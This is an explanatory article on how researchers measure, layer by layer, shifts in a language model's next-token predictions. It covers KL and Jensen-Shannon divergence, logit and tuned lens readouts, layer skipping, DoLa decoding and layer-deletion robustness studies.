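# Measuring, layer by layer, where a language model's next-token predictions are sensitive to disturbance

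## What does it mean to measure a shift in next-token predictions at a layer?

A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It does this through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and around a hundred in some large ones, and each layer changes the vectors that produce the final prediction. To measure how much the prediction shifts at a layer, researchers take two probability distributions, for instance one from the intact model and one from the same model with that layer disabled, and compute a number for how different they are. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve over depth. Researchers might use such a curve to locate where a model computes its answer or to choose which layers to train further. How well the curve supports those uses depends on which two distributions they compared and how they measured the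 difference.

### From text to a probability for every token

Almost all current language models are transformers. The description below follows the standard account in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The model first splits its input into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). It then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, while large models now use several thousand.

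These vectors pass through the layers. A layer (many papers say "block") has two working parts. Attention lets each token position draw on the vectors at other positions, but only at its own and earlier ones, so nothing flows backwards from later text. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

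h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the vector that one token position holds after layer ℓ, while a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the updates from attention and from the feed-forward network. The state after the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus every update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream, a name still in use. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream at a given position represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token from the last layer's state.

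An output head turns the last hidden state into probabilities. It rescales the vector (the "final normalisation"), multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, and so produces one score, or logit, for each token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step in a line:

p = softmax( LN(h(L)) · W )

L is the number of layers, LN is the normalisation and W is the matrix. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1. Suppose the prompt is Jurafsky and Martin's "Thanks for all the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "fish", "help" and "memories", with scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are 7.03, 1.99 and 1.00, and dividing them by their total gives probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the probabilities,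 which is one reason to compare distributions rather than raw scores.

The output head runs at every position in the input, so a passage of 200 tokens yields 200 next-token distributions. To generate more than one new token, the system appends each token it picks to the input and runs the model again.

Hidden states have the same length at every depth, so a researcher can apply the output head to the hidden state at any layer. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the researcher can also skip a layer, and the next one still receives a vector of the right shape.

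### Putting a number on the distance

The older of the two usual measures is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln[ P(t) / Q(t) ]

where the sum runs over every token t. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One can think of it as an average penalty: if tokens really arrive with the frequencies in P, KL(P‖Q) is the extra surprise, per token, for someone who expected Q.

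KL is awkward because it depends on the order of the two distributions and has no upper limit. KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows. Softmax produces exact zeros only through rounding, so infinite values are uncommon in language models, but very large ones are fairly common.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence repairs both faults by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

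JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Swapping P and Q doesn't change JS. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019) gives a short argument for its upper bound. M(t) is at least half of P(t), so P(t)/M(t) is at most 2 and KL(P‖M) is at most ln 2. The same holds for Q. JS therefore lies between 0 and ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and equals ln 2 only when no token has positive probability under both P and Q.

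Suppose a disturbance moves the toy prediction from P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Token by token, the sum for JS goes like this:

| Token | P | Q | M | P·ln(P/M) | Q·ln(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.1688 | −0.1274 |
| help | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.0811 | +0.1151 |
| memories | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.0405 | +0.0575 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0472 | 0.0452 |

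The JS divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.046 nats. The KL divergence is about 0.184 nats from P to Q and 0.192 nats from Q to P. JS is roughly a quarter of KL here, which is typical. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between distributions, and each distribution is half as far from the midpoint as from the other distribution.

To interpret the JS of 0.046, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a token from P on heads or from Q on tails, and shows only the token. JS is the average information the token gives about the toss. If JS were ln 2, the token would always reveal the result. At 0.046, it gives on average about 7 per cent of the information needed to determine the result, so a single token would be poor evidence of whether the disturbance had taken place.

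Some papers compute JS with base-2 logarithms, which makes its maximum 1 and the example's value 0.067 bits. Others report the square root, which is 0.215 for the example when JS is computed with natural logarithms. Nielsen notes that the square root satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. JS itself can violate this inequality.

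JS has the clearest advantage over KL when two predictions barely overlap. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared a model's film recommendations after conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. The first token of a film title might have a substantial probability after one conversation and almost none after the other. KL can then grow arbitrarily large because of that single token, and a few such cases would dominate any average.

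Near its upper bound, however, JS barely distinguishes a severe disturbance from a far more severe one. For two tokens with P = (0.99, 0.01) and Q = (0.01, 0.99), KL is 4.5 nats and JS is 0.637. If the probabilities in both distributions are sharpened to 0.9999 and 0.0001, KL doubles to 9.2, but JS rises only to 0.692. It is therefore hard to rank layers whose JS values are all close to 0.69.

JS divergence also does not show which tokens changed in probability, or whether the prediction improved. It is summed over the whole vocabulary, but a few tokens usually contribute most of the total. In the high-divergence cases that Yan and colleagues inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for more than 90 per cent of the divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. Those 20 were mostly the opening fragments of titles, but the divergence could be just as high if probability shifted between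 near-synonyms, or between a line break and a full stop.

### When the top token stays put

Many systems output the most probable token, but a shift in the prediction often leaves that token unchanged. If the toy prediction moves from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), JS is about 0.033 nats and "fish" loses more than a third of its probability, but it remains the most probable token. A much smaller shift can change the top token. Moving from (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) to (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) replaces "fish" with "help", though JS is only 0.00025 nats, less than a hundredth as large. A count of changed top tokens would therefore include only the second shift.

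Some researchers therefore report both. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time in several openly released models. At the end of training, skipping a layer of the small model Pythia-160M changed the top token at 36.9 per cent of positions on average, with a mean JS of 0.12 nats. For the much larger OLMo-2 7B, on different text, the figures were 13.1 per cent and 0.018 nats. JS differs between the two models by a factor of nearly seven, but the rate of changed top tokens differs by a factor of less than three, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

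### Reading a state and disturbing it

So far P and Q have been any two distributions. In practice they come from one of two quite different procedures.

A layer readout leaves the model's computation alone. The researcher takes the hidden state after some intermediate layer and sends it directly to the output head, as the logit lens does:

r(ℓ) = softmax( LN(h(ℓ)) · W )

*What do your logits know?* (2026) defines this readout as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the residual stream. One run of the model yields a readout for every layer. The researcher can compare each readout with the next layer's, to see how much that layer changed the decoded prediction, or with the final output, to see how far the prediction still is from it. The two comparisons can give different results. If a layer pushes the readout from "fish" to "help" and the following layer pushes it back,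 the layer-to-layer curve shows two large steps, while the curve of distances to the final output has a bump and then returns to its earlier value.

In an intervention, by contrast, the researcher changes something at one layer, runs the remaining layers on the altered state, and compares the final distribution with the one from an undisturbed run. For example, the researcher may skip the layer (block bypass) or copy in a hidden state from a run on another prompt (activation patching). Each layer tested needs a fresh pass through at least the layers above it.

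Skipping the last layer can be equivalent to reading out the layer below it, because both pass that lower layer's state directly to the output head. At earlier layers, intervention and readout differ because the later layers still process the altered state after an intervention, and they may amplify or cancel the change.

A layer can therefore score high on one measurement and low on the other. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", an early layer might add something about Rome to the stream at the position of "Colosseum", which attention in a later layer would carry to the end of the prompt. The readout at the final position would hardly move at the early layer, yet skipping that layer could make the answer wrong. Conversely, a middle layer might bring "Rome" to the top of the readout when later layers would have put it there anyway, so skipping the middle layer would change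 the answer little. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first in a readout at layer 10, and that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

A teaching page from Northeastern University describes a case in which the gap has mattered. When a model translates between two non-English languages, its middle layers often decode to English words. The model may be translating through English, or the output head, which learned mostly from English text, may simply map many kinds of vectors to English tokens. The readouts alone give no causal evidence that later layers use the English words, so testing this requires disturbing the state and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

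Readouts show when a prediction becomes visible through the output head, while interventions show what the output depends on. This dependence is usually more interesting, but interventions can mismeasure it. Removing a layer puts the model in a state that training never prepared it for, so some of the resulting damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the layer's normal contribution.

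### The sensitivity profile

Collecting the results of an intervention over all layers gives a sensitivity profile. Write p for the intact model's distribution at a given text position, and q(ℓ) for the distribution at the same position when the researcher disturbs layer ℓ. Then

S(ℓ) = average over positions of JS( p, q(ℓ) )

and the profile is S(ℓ) plotted against ℓ. KL divergence, or the share of positions at which the top token changes, can take the place of JS.

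The procedure of Tao and colleagues is representative. They skipped each layer in turn, except the first and last, and tested the model on 18 passages of 257 tokens. This gave 256 predictions per passage and 4,608 per skipped layer. Both the intact and the disturbed model received the true text at every position, regardless of what they had just predicted ("teacher forcing"). Otherwise, one changed token early on would lead the two models to write different sentences, and everything after it would reflect the new wording as well as the missing layer. The resulting profile therefore describes single predictions on fixed text, not how a whole answer would turn out if the disturbed model wrote it unaided.

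The same average over thousands of positions can come from very different patterns. A value of 0.02 nats might mean that predictions shifted slightly at every position, or that they changed almost completely at one position in thirty and stayed the same at the rest. The second pattern is more likely for a layer that matters only for, say, arithmetic or recalling names, and whether the measurement detects such a layer depends on the choice of text.

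### Sensitive, important, worth training

The peak of a profile shows only which layer had the largest measured shift in next-token predictions. Measuring this shift does not test whether that layer is important, or whether being important would make it the one to train.

Saying that a layer is sensitive to disturbance means that a specified change to that layer, on specified text, moved the output by a specified amount. When a researcher skips a layer, the effect depends on both the size of the missing update and how strongly the remaining layers respond to its absence, so Tao and colleagues measured the two separately. Skipping a layer with a very large update that has little effect on the layers above can change the output as much as skipping one with a small update that all the layers above depend on.

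Whether a sensitive layer is also important depends on what "important" means. The lecture slides of *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025*, from the ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, use a causal definition, on which a component is important if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. A sensitive layer meets that definition almost automatically. Most people mean something stronger, that the layer performs a computation the task requires or that the model could not manage without it. A shift in probabilities does not establish that performance on a task has suffered, since the top token may stay the same and the answer may still be correct. A low score does not establish that a layer is dispensable either. If two layers supply the same piece of information, skipping either one barely changes the output because the other still supplies it, but skipping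 both severely disrupts the output. Both layers would score low even though their shared function is vital. Tao and colleagues accordingly warn that the effects of skipping layers one by one do not show that it is safe to remove several together.

The damage from skipping a layer does not directly measure how much the model would gain from training it. Skipping a layer removes its entire update, whereas training changes its weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on new text. The same peak in sensitivity can support opposite advice. A highly sensitive layer may be the best place to train, because small changes there have large effects on the output. Or it may be better to leave that layer unchanged, because those effects could wreck abilities the model already has, and to train less sensitive layers, which have room to learn something new. Both arguments are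 plausible, and further measurements on the model before this training cannot settle which is right. That requires an experiment that trains only the layers the profile picks out and compares the result with training an equal number of randomly chosen layers and with training all of them.

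## At which layers does the prediction take shape?

Layer readouts take the least compute of any approach to this question, since they need only one run of the model. But the layer at which the prediction appears to take shape depends on how the researcher decodes the hidden states and which distributions they compare.

### The logit lens

The best-known readout, the logit lens, comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The post examined the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This version has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To read layer 20, for example, the researcher applies the output head directly to that layer's hidden state, skipping layers 21 to 48. The researcher can then examine the top token at that layer, the rank of the full model's top token, or the KL divergence from the final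 distribution.

With the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input, the earliest readouts were sometimes nonsense, and somewhat later ones tended to be sensible but wrong. After "an aut", for example, some middle layers decoded to "oreceptor" before later layers decoded to "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". At most positions, the model's final prediction already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

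One prompt behaved differently. It used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it, so the obvious next token was a second "plasma". The model predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the readouts until the last few layers. Before then, the hidden states must have preserved the information from the prompt in a form that the output head could not decode.

It is a little surprising that the lens works, because training never requires the output head to decode intermediate states. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why it does. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

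### When the output head misreads a state

Some models don't follow these tendencies. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the one the model had just received rather than a plausible next one.

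A logit lens readout can look reasonable and still be systematically off, because the lens favours certain tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the readouts at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B over a large body of text and compared the result with the model's average final prediction. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased, but the KL divergence between them was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which has about 75 times as many parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

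Part of the problem is that the missing layers would have added a contribution with a nonzero average, and the output head was fitted to states that include it. The coordinates of the hidden states also drift with depth, so a head fitted to the last layer can decode states from much earlier layers incorrectly. In Pythia 12B, for example, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the hidden states from there on.

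The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a small trained translator at each layer:

t(ℓ) = softmax( LN( A(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ) · W )

The vector b(ℓ) stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A(ℓ) converts the state into the coordinates of the last layer. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Training adjusts only A and b, not the language model, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the readout, over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training does little to reward the translator for learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

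The resulting readouts were much less biased and predicted text better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens, then removed them during an ordinary run of the model. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

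Different lenses can give opposite results. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top token at each layer. With the tuned lens, more than 75 per cent of the top tokens after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens in the corpus, compared with 33 per cent of the model's final predictions. About 80 per cent of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, however, early layers mostly decoded to tokens outside the thousand most common.

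Gupta and colleagues attribute the rare tokens to the logit lens's failure on early states, and see the common ones as the model's own statistical guesses. To test this, they trained a new tuned lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less towards the training loss. In the early layers "the" was still the second most frequent top token, so the loss is unlikely to have created the pattern. But the model itself may not be making these guesses, because a translator that can extract little from an early state does best by outputting the average next-token distribution, and b(ℓ) can supply that without using the state.

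### Two curves from the same readouts

Researchers can plot either the layer-to-layer shift in the readouts or their distance from the final output. The shift at layer ℓ is

shift(ℓ) = JS( r(ℓ−1), r(ℓ) )

and the distance from the final distribution p is

distance(ℓ) = JS( r(ℓ), p )

Some papers use KL in place of JS. An invented model with four layers and three tokens shows how far apart the two curves can be:

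| Layer | fish | help | memories | Shift from previous layer | Distance from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – | 0.290 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.310 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0 |

Layer 2 shifts the readout by far the most, because it replaces "memories" with "help" as the top token. But the model's final answer is "fish", so this shift brings the readout only 0.067 closer to the final distribution. Layer 3 shifts the readout much less but brings it 0.169 closer. "Fish" becomes the top token only at layer 4. So one could say that the prediction takes shape at layer 2, 3 or 4, depending on the criterion.

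### Late jumps in a vision-language model

*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the shift between adjacent layers to study LLaVA-1.5, which converts a picture into vectors and feeds them, along with a written prompt, into Vicuna, a 32-layer text model. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe images from the AMBER and MSCOCO collections and applied the output head directly to each layer's state, without a trained translator.

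The JS divergence between neighbouring layers was large in the shallow layers. It fell sharply near layer 18, and for many tokens it then stayed close to zero up to the output. Around layer 20, the probability of the token the model eventually produced rose from almost zero to a substantial value. Predictions of punctuation and words copied from the prompt changed little after that. But for some words that carried more of the content, such as "boy" and "standing", the divergence jumped again in isolated deep layers, which Wang and colleagues call mutation layers.

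They connect these jumps with hallucination, in which the model describes things that are not in the picture. In their examples, the correct word often ranked first before the jump and a wrong word ranked first after it, as when "dog" replaced "sheep" and "red" replaced "black". They attribute this to the text model being far larger than the image encoder and having learned from far more data. Once the information from the image has settled, deep layers may add expectations from text, such as that apples are red, and these sometimes override what the picture shows.

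To test this, the researchers skipped groups of layers. When they skipped the quiet layers between about layer 18 and the late jump, the descriptions kept their meaning, including their errors. Skipping only the jump layers preserved most of the description and corrected some errors, in one case changing "toothbrush" to "food". When they skipped everything from the sharp drop to the last five layers, the text barely resembled the original and contained more hallucinations. The quiet layers therefore contributed to the description, or at least the model could not preserve it with both groups skipped.

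The hallucination account is based on a few worked examples. A late jump also preceded correct words such as "boy", so it can't serve as a warning sign until someone counts how often it precedes errors and how often it precedes correct descriptions. The high values in shallow layers, where the eventual tokens had almost no probability, are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues read these large shifts as knowledge evolving rapidly. But the shifts could equally come from applying the output head to states it can't decode, where small changes in the vector produce large, meaningless changes in the readout.

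### DoLa: choosing a layer by its distance from the output

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) measured how far each layer's readout was from the final distribution while LLaMA-7B answered questions. When the model was asked for the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, the distance was close to zero from the middle layers onwards for words such as "was" and "the" and for phrases copied from the question. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the distance stayed high into the last few layers. Chuang and colleagues inferred that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge, and proposed a method that amplifies the changes those layers made.

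At each new token, DoLa finds the layer m, among a set of candidates, with the largest JS divergence from the final layer. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown between the two:

score(t) = ln[ p(t) / r(m)(t) ]

Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability remain candidates. Otherwise, a very improbable token could get the highest score just because its probability started even lower. Softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

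In the invented model above, layer 1 is furthest from the output. Dividing the final probabilities by those of layer 1 gives 7, 2 and 0.125, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "fish" from 0.70 to 0.77. The choice of layer matters a good deal, since using layer 3 instead would have lowered "fish" to 0.56 and raised "memories" from 0.10 to 0.32.

The original experiments with DoLa showed large gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of questions on which LLaMA-7B ranked the best answer first (MC1) rose from 25.6 to 32.2 per cent, and the share of probability that went to true answers (MC2) rose from 40.6 to 63.8 per cent. Results on other tests were more modest. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 10.8 to 10.5 per cent for the 7B model and rose from 51.2 to 54.0 per cent for the 65B model.

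Retests have confirmed the effect on several base models, which have had no extra training to follow instructions, but found little of it on the same multiple-choice questions in instruction-tuned ones. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, repeated the TruthfulQA experiment on the original LLaMA models and on newer base models such as Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, tried DoLa on instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral models:

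| Retest or original | Model | MC1, ordinary → DoLa | MC2, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 |
| Sakai and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 31.5 → 36.8 | 47.5 → 57.7 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 → 38.7 | 58.6 → 56.7 |
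| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.1 → 44.3 | 65.1 → 63.6 |

The gain was probably so small for the instruction-tuned Llama model because its early readouts were almost perfectly uniform. On 1,000 trivia questions, Yu and colleagues found that the early readouts DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and its maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76 nats. Dividing the final probabilities by a nearly constant number leaves the surviving tokens in the same order, so the contrast had almost no effect.

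Yu and colleagues attribute this flatness to the absence of the upper layers, which sharpen the prediction. DoLa's decoding method may also contribute, because its published formula applies the vocabulary matrix to the hidden state but leaves out the final normalisation. Hidden states are much shorter vectors in early layers than in late ones, so without normalisation the early layers' scores would all be small, and softmax would turn them into nearly equal probabilities. Two readouts this flat are almost identical, so the adjacent-layer curve would lie close to zero around such layers, whereas in LLaVA it was high up to layer 18.

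The retests also raise doubts about JS as a way to choose the layer. DoLa first uses a validation set to select a range of layers, then picks the layer in that range with the largest JS distance from the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was consistently the lowest layer available: layer 16 when the range was the upper half of the network, and layer 0 when it was the lower half. Sakai and colleagues found nearly the same in the original LLaMA-7B, where JS picked layer 16 for more than 80 per cent of tokens on TruthfulQA. This is expected if the distance from the output mostly falls with depth, because the largest distance in any range is then at its lowest layer. The choice of layer was meant to adapt to each token, but it is nearly fixed once the validation set has been used to select the range.

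The benefit also doesn't require a large JS divergence. Sakai and colleagues instead chose the layer whose attention was concentrated on the fewest earlier tokens. For LLaMA-7B, this rule picked layers between 22 and 30, much closer to the output than the layers DoLa picks. MC1 was slightly lower than with DoLa, at 33.4 per cent, but MC2 reached 62.8. On other models, the differences between the two rules were mostly small. If such different layers work about equally well, DoLa's success is weak evidence about the depth at which facts enter the prediction.

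In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that no single contrast layer suits every candidate token, so they instead track how each candidate's probability grows through the layers. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented this method, it raised MC1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 40.0 per cent but lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics by more than four points.

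### How deep is the point of settling?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The KL divergence between the lens's readout and the final prediction began to drop around the middle of the network, and the readout's top five tokens began to overlap with the final five at about the same depth. The layers' updates also changed there. In much of the first half they pointed against the residual stream, erasing part of it, while in the second half they mostly reinforced it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model refines a prediction instead of computing new intermediate results.

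Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, attached numbers to this transition in twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that DeepSeek had trained for long reasoning. They marked the "effective depth" of a model in three ways:

- the layer where updates switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it
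- the layer where the KL divergence of the logit lens from the final output drops below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3

For the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the switch in the direction of the updates came at 69 per cent of the network's depth, the KL mark at 95 per cent and the overlap mark at 97 per cent. Across all models and three sets of tasks, the switch in direction came between 43 and 75 per cent, and the overlap mark between 86 and 97 per cent. The KL mark came between 75 and 95 per cent in every case but one.

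In the remaining case, a 1.5B reasoning model on GSM8K, the KL mark came at 7 per cent. The same model scored 75 per cent on HellaSwag and 89 per cent on competition mathematics, so it seems unlikely that its predictions on GSM8K settled that early. KL has no upper limit, so one very large value at the first readout could put every later layer below half the maximum. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens-based measures are somewhat unstable.

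They found no consistent sign that harder problems, or training for long reasoning, pushed the transition deeper, and concluded that language models leave much of their depth underused. The case for underuse looks much stronger on one measure than on another, because a transition at two thirds of the depth leaves a third of the layers only refining the prediction, while a transition at 95 per cent leaves hardly any. Some of the gap between the measures may come from the logit lens, which can make middle layers look further from the output than their content warrants.

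The final layer may contribute to the late drop. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how much each layer changes the hidden state's direction in a range of open models. Middle layers barely changed it, but the final layer turned the state sharply, and in deeper models this turn often began a layer or two earlier. An output head trained on states after the turn may well predict poorly from the states just before it.

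An average over all tokens also hides large differences between them. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's eventual choice became the top-ranked token in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. This happened at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Part of the reason determiners appear so early is that early tuned-lens readouts rank common tokens highly regardless of context, so they often match the eventual choice by chance.

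Factual answers took shape at later layers, and the first token usually took the most layers. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once the first part of a name is in the text, the rest is much easier to predict. An example from Yu and colleagues shows the same order in Llama 3.1. As the model wrote "Alexander Graham Bell", the distance from the final output rounded to 0.00 by layer 26 for "Bell" and by layer 30 for "Graham", but was still above zero at layer 30 for "Alexander". A profile computed on text full of names would therefore place the settling point deeper than one computed on ordinary prose, even in the same model.

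Protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, show a more gradual version of the pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to several sizes of ESM2, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence. The KL divergence from the final output declined slowly with depth, without a sharp drop in the middle. Siji and colleagues take this to mean that late layers mainly adjust confidence and seldom change the predicted amino acid. In the larger models, though, agreement with the final top choice rose most steeply in the last layers, so a fair number of top choices must still have changed there.

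### An answer can be present before it is legible

All these curves show what the output head can decode, with or without a translator in front of it. Sometimes this matches what the output depends on. Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the two agree. They took the hidden state at the answer position while a model judged the sentiment of a sentence, and copied it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they patched a layer beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

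In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this change came at about the depth where the tuned lens's top tokens first included only valid options. In Llama3-8B, the lens reached that point later than the change, because the word "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among its top tokens after the patched model had switched to sentiment answers.

nostalgebraist described a more extreme possibility. Imagine a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vectors it receives. The rotation loses no information, and the final prediction is the same, but the intermediate readouts no longer make sense. The distance from the output would then stay high until the last layer and collapse there, even though every layer had done the same work as its counterpart in GPT-2. A drop in the curve marks the depth at which the answer became legible to the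 output head. The layer at that depth may have computed the answer, or it may only have rewritten one that was already there.

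## Which layers does the output depend on most?

Researchers can measure how much a model's output depends on a layer by disabling that layer, running the rest of the model and seeing how much the output changes. In the models tested this way, disabling the first layer changes the output greatly, while disabling a single middle layer usually changes it little.

### Bypassing, zeroing and swapping

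Suppose the residual stream holds x just before two neighbouring layers, A and B. Write A(x) for the whole update that layer A computes from x. There are three runs to compare:

- intact: x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))
- A bypassed: x + B(x)
- A and B swapped: x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))

Zeroing A's update has the same effect as bypassing A, because adding zero leaves the stream unchanged. The two methods differ only when a researcher zeroes part of a layer. For example, if the researcher zeroes only the attention update, the feed-forward network still runs, but on a state that lacks attention's contribution.

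Real states are long vectors, but single numbers can show how the runs differ. Let x be 10, let A always add 2, and let B add a tenth of whatever it receives. The intact run gives 10 + 2 + 1.2 = 13.2. Bypassing A gives 10 + 1 = 11, a loss of 2.2, which consists of A's 2 and the 0.2 that B would have added in response. Swapping the layers gives 10 + 1 + 2 = 13, a loss of only 0.2, because both layers still contribute and only B's response to A is missing.

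### Fragile ends and a tolerant middle

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each adjacent pair, in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. They ran the models on a million tokens of mixed text and measured the KL divergence between the disturbed and intact outputs, and the share of positions where the top token stayed the same.

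The disturbed models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions without further training. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. Without their first layer, the models spread probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

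Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' operations give much the same result in either order. The damage varied with depth in a similar way on three benchmarks, including HellaSwag.

In an earlier deletion experiment, Belrose and colleagues likewise found that only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token in nats, so a doubling means the loss has risen by ln 2, or about 0.69.

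### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages, which they call detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They based this on the results above and further measurements on 16 models, including members of the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

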